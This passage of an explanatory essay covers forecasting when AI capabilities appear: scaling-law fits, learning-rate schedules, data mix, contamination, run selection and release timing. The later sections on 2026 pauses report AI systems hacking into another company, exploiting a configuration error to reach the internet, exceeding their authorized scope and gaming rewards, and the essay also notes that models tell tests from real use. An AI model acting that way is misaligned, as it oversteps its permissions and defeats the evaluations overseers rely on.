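| Twice as many copies of the relevant token | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The effects agree in direction but differ in size. Zucchet and colleagues found that the exponents also depend on the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), the architecture and details of the task. A forecaster could use this work to predict the direction of an effect, but would have to measure its size again.

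The second task used by Zucchet and colleagues requires an induction head. The model sees a list of paired symbols followed by the first half of one pair, and has to supply the other half. They defined onset as reaching 5% accuracy. Doubling the number of pairs multiplied the onset time by about 4.8, and doubling the number of possible symbols multiplied it by about 1.7. Repeating the relevant pair within a sequence cut the onset time to as little as a quarter. Asking about two favoured symbols more often across the whole data set cut it to as little as half, even on test data without repetition. With too much repetition, models learned shortcuts that failed on the test data, such as choosing the most frequent answer.

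These results seem to contradict the batch-and-context law, in which longer contexts make the onset earlier, but the tasks differ. In Zucchet and colleagues' task, each sequence has one answer, so a longer sequence adds distractions but nothing more to learn from. A language model predicts every token in a passage, so a longer context provides more predictions per step and more repeated phrases. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits eventually level off, after which the difficulty of finding the right token delays the onset. They saw signs of later onsets at their longest contexts but describe this explanation as only plausible. Current commercial models have far longer contexts than any in the study, so applying the law to them would be risky.

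### Why an unfinished run is not a shorter run

A fitted slope also depends on the learning rate, especially on how the rate falls during a run. A high learning rate lets a model improve quickly but keeps its weights jumping around. Lowering the rate lets the weights settle, which reduces the loss further.

Many developers use a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak down to, typically, a tenth of that peak. At step 50,000, the learning rate is still at 55% of its peak in a run planned for 100,000 steps, but at 10% in a run planned for 50,000. Both models have seen the same amount of text by then, but the one from the longer run will usually have a higher loss, so stopping the longer run at that step does not produce the same model as the shorter run.

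In one experiment in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) cut the learning rate to less than a third of its value after 8,000 steps. This eventually lowered the loss by about 0.09 nats relative to a constant-rate run, compared at points where the two runs' learning rates so far had the same sum.

A difference of 0.09 in loss can greatly change the compute at which a fitted trend crosses a threshold. In the worked scaling-law example, the loss reaches the threshold of 1.90 at about 102 times the compute of the largest run. If all the losses in that fit had come from unfinished runs, and finishing each run would have lowered its loss by 0.09, finished models would reach the threshold at about 9 times that compute. Mixing finished and unfinished runs also distorts the fitted slope. The slope is too shallow when the small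 runs are finished and the large one is not, and too steep in the reverse case.

Choshen and colleagues found that mid-run checkpoints improve loss forecasts. Their result is consistent with this bias, since their typical error of about 4% was large enough to hide much of it. But adding more checkpoints from the same point in the schedule will not average out the bias.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

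The best-known dispute about training settings and scaling is over how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.88. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.5. With a hundred times more compute, the best model would be about 58 times larger and trained on less than twice as much text under the first estimate, while both model size and text would grow tenfold under the second.

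Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that Kaplan's team erred by not matching the learning rate decay to each run's length. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with more than 900 runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. It reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected the team's choices one after another. The exponents below are from one of the paper's two data sets, and the other gave similar values.

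| Setup | Exponent | Growth in best model size for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 | 47 times |
| Also count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 | 26 times |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 16 times |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 14 times |
| Tune each model size, with no decay | 0.50 | 10 times |

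The first correction counts the compute used by the layer that turns a model's internal state into predictions, which Kaplan's team had left out. This layer accounts for little of the compute in a large model but most of it in a very small one. The second correction concerns warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens at every model size. The ideal training run for some small models was shorter than that, so the long warmup made them appear to need more text than they did.

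Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run changed the exponent only slightly, although Hoffmann had proposed the mismatch as the explanation for the gap. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size closed most of the remaining gap, even when the learning rate stayed constant during training. The original batches were so large that the best small runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues report that Pearce and Song independently reached part of the same conclusion with much smaller models.

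Decay still matters for forecasts of loss. Porian and colleagues found that it lowered the loss substantially, by more as compute grew, and seemed to steepen the slope. Better warmup and tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats in the smallest runs but did little for the largest, so a forecaster who neglects them will tend to fit a slope that is too steep.

Suppose the smallest run in the worked example, with a thousandth of the largest run's compute, had a loss of 2.83 only because it was poorly tuned, and could have reached 2.63. If the floor is 1.70 and the largest run's loss of 2.10 is right, α drops from 0.150 to 0.122. The threshold crossing then moves from about 102 to about 290 times the largest run's compute, so the original forecast was far too early.

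In Porian and colleagues' experiments, a power law with a floor fitted the tuned models' losses and extrapolated well, but it extrapolated poorly for the other setups. An irregular loss curve may therefore be a sign of bad tuning, though a smooth curve doesn't rule it out.

### Predicting loss under a new schedule

A forecaster can include the learning-rate schedule in the formula instead of requiring every run to follow the same kind of schedule. Tissue and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, predict the loss at every step from the area under the learning-rate curve and a term for how much the rate has fallen. They report accurate predictions for other schedules after fitting only one or two runs.

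Luo and colleagues developed a more detailed version:

L(t) = L₀ + A·S(t)^(−α) − D(t)

S(t) is the sum of the learning rates up to step t, including the warmup. It serves as a measure of training time that grows faster when the learning rate is high. L₀, A and α are fitted constants. D(t) is the extra fall in loss from lowering the learning rate. Each cut contributes in proportion to its size, and its effect builds up over the following steps.

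For each model size, they fitted the formula to three runs of up to 24,000 steps and predicted the loss curves of runs with other schedules, some of them 72,000 steps long. The average error was about 0.004 to 0.005 nats for models with 25 million to 400 million parameters, far smaller than the 0.09-nat difference in loss that changing the learning rate can cause. They also used the formula to design a schedule that beat the cosine schedule. These results are strong evidence that the formula can forecast loss within one model size and one data set, but not that it extrapolates to a much larger model.

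Later work extends the idea in several directions:

- *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives the whole loss curve mathematically for a simpler kind of learning system, and its predictions matched simulations with three different schedules.
- *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) proposes that the removable part of the final loss shrinks with the square root of the run's length, provided that the peak learning rate shrinks in the same way. A run four times as long would halve it.
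- *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) treats batch size and learning rate together. A formula fitted to one schedule predicted the loss under another, without refitting, in models with 300 million parameters.
- *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a language model on a small budget, adapts Luo and colleagues' formula to its own runs and sets aside the last 20% of each loss curve for testing.

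All of these formulas predict loss, so forecasting a capability still requires a reliable link from loss to score. Luo and colleagues assume that the training text comes from the same source throughout the run, which often isn't true of commercial models.

### New data late in a run

Many developers now change the data mix towards the end of training, for example by adding more mathematics, code and worked answers. Suppose a model trains on web text for 90,000 steps and scores 12% on a mathematics test. The developer then switches to a mix rich in mathematics for the last 10,000 steps, and the score rises to 55%. With a capability threshold of 50%, the onset falls near the end of the run. Switching at step 40,000 might have moved the onset tens of thousands of steps earlier, and without the switch the model might never have reached the threshold.

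The onset is real, since the finished model can do the mathematics, but its timing reflects the developer's decision about when to change the data as much as the model's rate of learning. A forecaster who uses this onset time for the next run needs to know when that run's data will change. The learning rate is often falling when the data changes, so it could also have caused the jump. A laboratory can separate the two effects by starting two extra runs from the checkpoint at step 90,000, one with the old data and a falling learning rate, and the other with the new data and a constant learning rate.

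In Zhao and colleagues' retrained copies of Qwen, for example, more exam questions in the mix led to higher exam scores. Late data can also distort a slope fitted across models. If a developer uses the improved mix only for its newest and largest models, the slope combines the effects of scale and data, and the next increase in scale will bring a smaller gain unless the data improve again.

### Training on the test task

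The added data may also resemble the benchmark. Training on the test task means using knowledge of what a benchmark asks when choosing training data, for example by including many multiple-choice questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from contamination, in which the test questions themselves end up in the training data. They do not consider training on the test task cheating, but it makes models hard to compare if some have had much more of it than others.

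As a remedy, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues finetune each model on the same task-relevant data before testing it. A chart from their institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, shows the effect on MMLU. Before this finetuning, newer models appear to use compute better than older ones, and only large-scale models score high. Afterwards, old and new models follow the same trend, and scores begin to rise at a much smaller scale. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that apparent cases of emergence largely disappear, including some that the choice of metric can't explain.

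The result fits Snell and colleagues' finding that finetuning lets weaker models score above chance. It also means that part of a benchmark trend plotted against release date may come from developers preparing their models better for the test. Such a trend could slow once all developers do this.

However, the adjustment changes the forecast from what a model can do as it stands to what it can do after some practice. A forecaster who cares about the knowledge behind the answers should prefer the adjusted score. The unadjusted onset is the relevant one for predicting when a released model will perform a task without further training, even if practice caused that onset.

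Contamination can steepen a slope across model sizes. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) examined seven models on 13 benchmarks and found that, where there is still room to improve, larger models benefit more from contaminated data than smaller ones. For example, three models, each twice the size of the last, might score 30%, 40% and 50% on unseen questions. If contamination adds 2, 6 and 12 points, the measured scores are 32%, 46% and 62%. A straight line through the measured scores reaches 70% about half a doubling beyond the largest model, compared with two doublings for a line through the scores on unseen questions.

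### Equally tuned or identically set

Fitting a slope requires the runs at every scale to be equally well tuned, which usually means using different settings at different scales. Kaplan's team used the same batch size and warmup at every model size, which put the small models at a disadvantage. Good tuning need not take much compute compared with the rest of the work. Porian and colleagues' search for good settings took about a third more compute than one of their scaling experiments with a constant learning rate, but they estimate that a search using less than a tenth as much compute would have been enough.

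Comparing onset times requires keeping the batch size and learning rate the same across runs, because changing either can move the onset to a different step. A laboratory that tunes each model size properly therefore gets a better slope but onset times that are harder to compare. If it uses a batch four times as large for its bigger models, the law for induction heads predicts that their onset will come 40% earlier in steps and 140% later in tokens, even if model size has no effect. Someone looking only at steps could easily attribute the earlier onset to model size.

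The laboratory can avoid this by training a second set of runs with identical settings, or by using a conversion rule, such as one based on the sum of learning rates. Under that rule, halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps to an onset. This is not far from the 2.27-fold increase that Howe measured in the gap between alarm and onset, which made his fixed-step forecasts fail. But a match on one interval for one skill is weak support. To test the rule, the laboratory would need to fit it to some pilot settings and predict the onset at others, including a batch size and learning rate close to those of the planned run. For induction heads, this kind of check reveals errors that are not apparent from a correlation of 0.986.

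## What changes when developers choose which runs to start, stop and release?

A forecaster who turns an onset step into a public date must assume when the run will start and whether the developer will finish it and release the model.

### From an onset to a date

The public first sees a capability when a developer releases a model that has it:

public date = earliest of (start date + length of training + time between training and release)

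A run counts towards the earliest date only if it reaches the onset before it ends and the developer releases its model. The four runs below are invented.

| Run | Start | Onset | End of training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | April | May | Never |
| B | March | May | June | September |
| C | April | June | July | August |
| D | February | None | April, stopped early | Never |

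The capability first appears in April, in run A, but the public first sees it in August, from run C, the last run to reach it. If run C had reached it earlier, the public date would still be August, because training would still end in July. Cutting the wait after run B from three months to one would move the public date up to July. When an onset falls well inside a run, its exact timing matters to a developer who needs a warning but makes almost no difference to a release forecast.

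### How fast compute grows

If a capability needs a larger run than any so far, its date depends on how quickly developers scale up. When the largest run grows by a factor of *g* each year, a run *k* times the size of today's largest arrives after 12·ln(*k*)/ln(*g*) months. A capability that needs twice today's largest compute is about 5 months away if compute grows fivefold a year, and 12 months away if it doubles. The gap between these forecasts widens as the required run gets larger. In the worked scaling-law example, the crossing at 102 times the largest run is 2.9 years away with fivefold growth and 6.7 years away with doubling.

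Developers start their largest runs one at a time, whereas the formula treats growth as smooth. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than its predecessor. With steps of that size, capabilities that need 2 times and 90 times today's compute would arrive in the same release.

### Several chances at the same capability

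Zhao and colleagues' small addition models sometimes succeeded at sizes where most runs failed, so the date a capability first appears also depends on the number of runs. If each run has a 10% chance of success, ten independent runs have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of producing at least one success. A developer that finishes one such run a month is more likely than not to have a success by the seventh month. If two developers work at that pace, at least one is more likely than not to have a success by the fourth month.

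Independence is a strong assumption, because runs in one laboratory often share data and code. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the shared recipe can't produce the capability, and otherwise each run succeeds 20% of the time. A single run still has a 10% chance of success, but ten runs now have only a 45% chance of at least one success. Competitors with different recipes may therefore bring the date forward more than the same number of extra runs at one company.

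### Why a run stopped

When a developer stops a run before the onset, the onset time is censored, and the reason for stopping determines whether the remaining data are still a fair sample. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, half would reach the onset at step 60,000 and half at step 120,000, so the true success rate by step 60,000 is 50%. The developer stops 50 of the runs at step 50,000 and estimates that rate with the Kaplan–Meier method.

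| Which 50 runs the laboratory stops | Continuing runs that succeed by step 60,000 | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random, for example to free up hardware | About 25 of 50 | About 50% |
| Those that look slowest | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| Those in which a precursor has appeared | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Stopping runs for reasons unrelated to the capability makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Stopping unpromising runs makes the capability look easier to reach than it is, and stopping alarming ones makes it look further away. Stopping alarming runs is also a problem for the precursor alarms that Howe tested, because a developer that stops every run in which an alarm goes off will never find out which alarms were right. It could let a random few of those runs continue, which is reasonable for small models but may be unacceptable for a large one that could do real harm.

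If the developer stops a run after a test has shown the capability, the recorded onset time remains usable, but the records for other capabilities become biased. A company that halts a run because the model has become good at hacking will not see skills that tend to accompany hacking ability but appear later, so its records will make those skills look rarer or slower to develop.

METR has a similar problem when it times people on its tasks. It leaves failed attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for irrelevant reasons (METR, 2026). If it took a failure after five hours to mean that the task needs more than five, its measured task lengths would increase.

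### Releasing the best of several variants

Developers can also train several variants of a model and release only the best. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 4 points, that adds about 6 points to the public score. On an index that rises by 14 points a year, the public trend would reach any threshold about five months before the trend for typical variants.

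If the developer picks the best of ten variants every time, the fitted line moves up but its slope stays the same. The slope becomes misleading when the number of variants grows. Going from one variant to ten over two years would raise the apparent rate from 14 to about 17 points a year. Going from ten to a hundred over the next two years would add less, because the best of a hundred is only about one standard deviation above the best of ten.

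Most of this gain is real because the released model is more capable. But if the developer chooses by benchmark score, the chosen model will also tend to have been lucky on that benchmark, so it will do somewhat worse on new questions.

### A newer model from a smaller run

GPT-5 shows how a forecast based on compute can fail when a developer changes its plans for training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. OpenAI has not published the figures, but Epoch considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

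Epoch's explanation is that post-training had become a much better investment. Its rough figures for GPT-4.5 are $200 million for the main stage of training and $2 million for post-training. With the new methods for training models to reason, $20 million of main training and the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance. Applying those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

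As the next leading model, GPT-5 continued the trend in benchmark results by release date. But a forecast based on training compute would have predicted its abilities too late, because under the old pattern its main training would have needed about 10²⁷ calculations, and the forecaster would have been waiting for a run of that size.

GPT-5 fits a wider pattern. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. Compute for the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year, which would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period, but the largest models were not always the best. The fivefold rate is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the leading models of those years used.

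The compute used in a final training run also doesn't show a developer's total effort. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while its flagship run shrank. Much of that money pays for experiments, which give a developer more chances to find something that works.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

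If all later releases slipped by two weeks, the trend line plotted against release date would shift right but keep the same slope. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon on any given date would be about 7% lower than without the delay. No one could detect this difference in the public data, because the uncertainty in a single model's horizon is far larger.

A halt in training may also take months to affect releases, if it does at all, because it does not delay a model that is already waiting for release. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic had probably finished training Claude Fable 5.1 some time before its own summer pause.

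OpenAI also delayed the release of its Astra model because of the model's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing progress on its own model over such concerns. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

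This kind of delay can change the slope of the public trend. If every doubling of the time horizon added two weeks of safety work before release, a doubling time of 131 days inside the company would appear as 145 days in public. The 3.8 doublings to a one-month horizon in the earlier example would then take about 53 days longer in public, although the company's internal models would still reach that horizon on the original date. Restricted access further complicates the public date, because most users of Astra could not see the ability that had caused the delay.

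When a developer shelves a release, the public trend loses a data point. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal article in September 2026, reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). If the new model were no more capable than the shelved one, the delay of 17 to 47 days would put it between 9% and 22% below METR's trend line. If OpenAI used the extra weeks to improve the model, the new point could fall on the line, and the cancelled release would not be visible in the public trend.

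Release dates can give the wrong date for a capability's first appearance. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. GPT-6.1 may have reached that level earlier, but a trend in release dates would still put the first appearance in November, when Astra was released.

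OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, but the company did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, outside forecasters could not know that training had resumed.

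Anthropic interrupted training more selectively. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes pausing higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, for several weeks. Most had resumed by the end of August. Such a pause may slow the development of the dangerous skills those environments teach while other skills keep improving, so a general index of ability could fail to show the slowdown.

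The company also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. A developer can't record a capability's onset while it isn't testing for that capability, so a pause in testing widens the range of possible onset dates.

In February, after Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of gaming its rewards, Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments. If the model acquired a skill during those three days, it may have had to acquire it again after the restart, perhaps at a different step. Anyone timing onsets in such a run should exclude the discarded steps from the released model's onset time, but include them when working out the date on which the company first had a model with the skill.

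A developer can change its stated rules for stopping training, so they are not a stable basis for a forecast. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that the company rolled back this commitment in February 2026.

### Forecasts with slower compute growth

The pauses lasted weeks, but a lasting slowdown in compute would move dates much further. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model what would happen to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If both uses of compute grow at the same rate *g*, then

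growth rate of the horizon = γ·(1 + λ/β)·*g*

Here γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, λ is how much experiments speed up research, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If all three stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With those projections, a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend.

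A slowdown delays more distant thresholds longer because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after it begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months for two years and then once a year. A threshold four doublings away is not delayed, one six doublings away comes a year late, and one eight doublings away comes two years late. The 2033 date is also less applicable now because it is based on METR's older seven-month doubling time. If the faster recent growth continues, models will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success before 2028, and a slowdown that began in 2028 would delay only later milestones.

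The evidence for the model is modest. Whitfill and colleagues checked whether the horizon follows the same power law in compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. After allowing for differences in level, a single shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% when they also adjusted for how well each model's compute was divided between size and data. They saw some levelling off among the largest models and do not consider the test decisive.

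A crucial assumption is that algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If compute has been growing fourfold a year, effective compute has grown 14-fold a year. Suppose compute growth drops to twofold a year. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, a threshold four years away on the old trend would take about 5.4 years to reach. If their progress slows in proportion, it would take eight. We can't tell from past data which is right, because compute and algorithms have improved together.

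AI systems that do research could also sustain progress without more compute, though the model assumes they can't. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that progress would accelerate without growth in other inputs if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, based on a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic staff, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably exaggerated. They also expect the gain per point to increase, so the model's assumption may not hold for long.

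### Algorithms that pay off only in large runs

Some improvements to algorithms may save much compute only in large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that came before them. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the other changes they tested helped about equally at every scale and together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

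They extrapolated these results to the amount of compute developers used in 2023. In logarithmic terms, 88% of the gains they could account for came from the switch to transformers and Hoffmann's correction to the balance between model size and data, two changes whose value depends on scale. If this is right, much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms came from building larger models that benefited more from a few old ideas.

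The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. When they fitted formulas to published results, changes in how steeply loss falls with scale seemed to contribute very little.

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues shows how this could affect a trend. The usual model sets capability equal to algorithmic efficiency, A, times training compute, T. Their extreme alternative sets it equal to min(A, T)·T, so better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. The numbers in the table are invented.

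| A | T | Capability if it equals A·T | Capability if it equals min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

While A and T rise together, the two models give identical results, so a forecaster would fit the same slope to both. They differ only in the third row, where compute has stopped growing. Under the second model, capability then stays at T² no matter how much the algorithms improve.

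Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this pessimistic forecast. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have an incentive to look for methods that use small runs better, as university laboratories already do. Forecasts based on the old slope would still be unreliable, but progress might slow without stopping.

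### Investment that responds to results

Compute growth depends partly on how well models perform. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, includes this feedback. Investment funds compute and research, which allow AI to automate more tasks. Automation raises economic output, part of which funds further investment. Rapid expansion is costly in the model, so spending can't reach its ideal level at once. In an optional setting, investors are unsure how much automation a given amount of compute will allow, and they revise their beliefs as results come in.

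Assuming a fixed growth rate gives too narrow a range of dates. In a simple example, a capability needs 16 times the compute of today's largest training run, and the largest run's compute is growing fourfold a year, so the forecast is two years. After the first year, investors look at the latest models. If they are impressed, compute grows eightfold a year and the capability arrives 20 months from now. If they are disappointed, compute only doubles each year and it arrives after 36 months. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is 28 months, four months later than the original forecast, because a slowdown adds more time than an equal speed-up removes.

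*GATE* is more useful for exploring such feedback than for dating a capability. It leaves out the supply of data, and it treats improvements in algorithms as equally valuable at every scale, an assumption that Gundlach and colleagues dispute. In the model, a single planner chooses investment to benefit society, whereas OpenAI's decisions about GPT-5 seem to have depended heavily on competition. People other than investors can also slow growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

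### How often developers test

Even a developer with full access to its own models can date an onset only to the interval between two tests. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how the companies plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Anthropic's current framework commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic may test more often than it reports, but an outsider who relies on the reports could date an onset only to the interval between them. At a doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.6 in three months and 2.6 in six.

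Tests can also miss a capability. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. With perfect tests every six months, the average delay between onset and detection is three months. If each test independently misses the capability one time in five, the average rises to four and a half months. The delay could be much longer if misses are not independent, and a model that recognizes one test may well recognize the next.

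Deciding whether a model meets a threshold also takes time. OpenAI said in early August that Astra might meet its Critical threshold, and concluded on 1 September that it did. The onset came at some unknown point during training, not on either of those dates.

A developer could schedule tests by compute instead of by date, for example each time its largest run doubles in size. Tests would then be about 5 months apart if the largest run grew fivefold each year, and 12 months apart if it grew twofold. At either pace, the tests would be equally precise about how much compute an ability required to appear. But this schedule would fail for a model like GPT-5, which gained new abilities from a smaller run and so would not have triggered a test.
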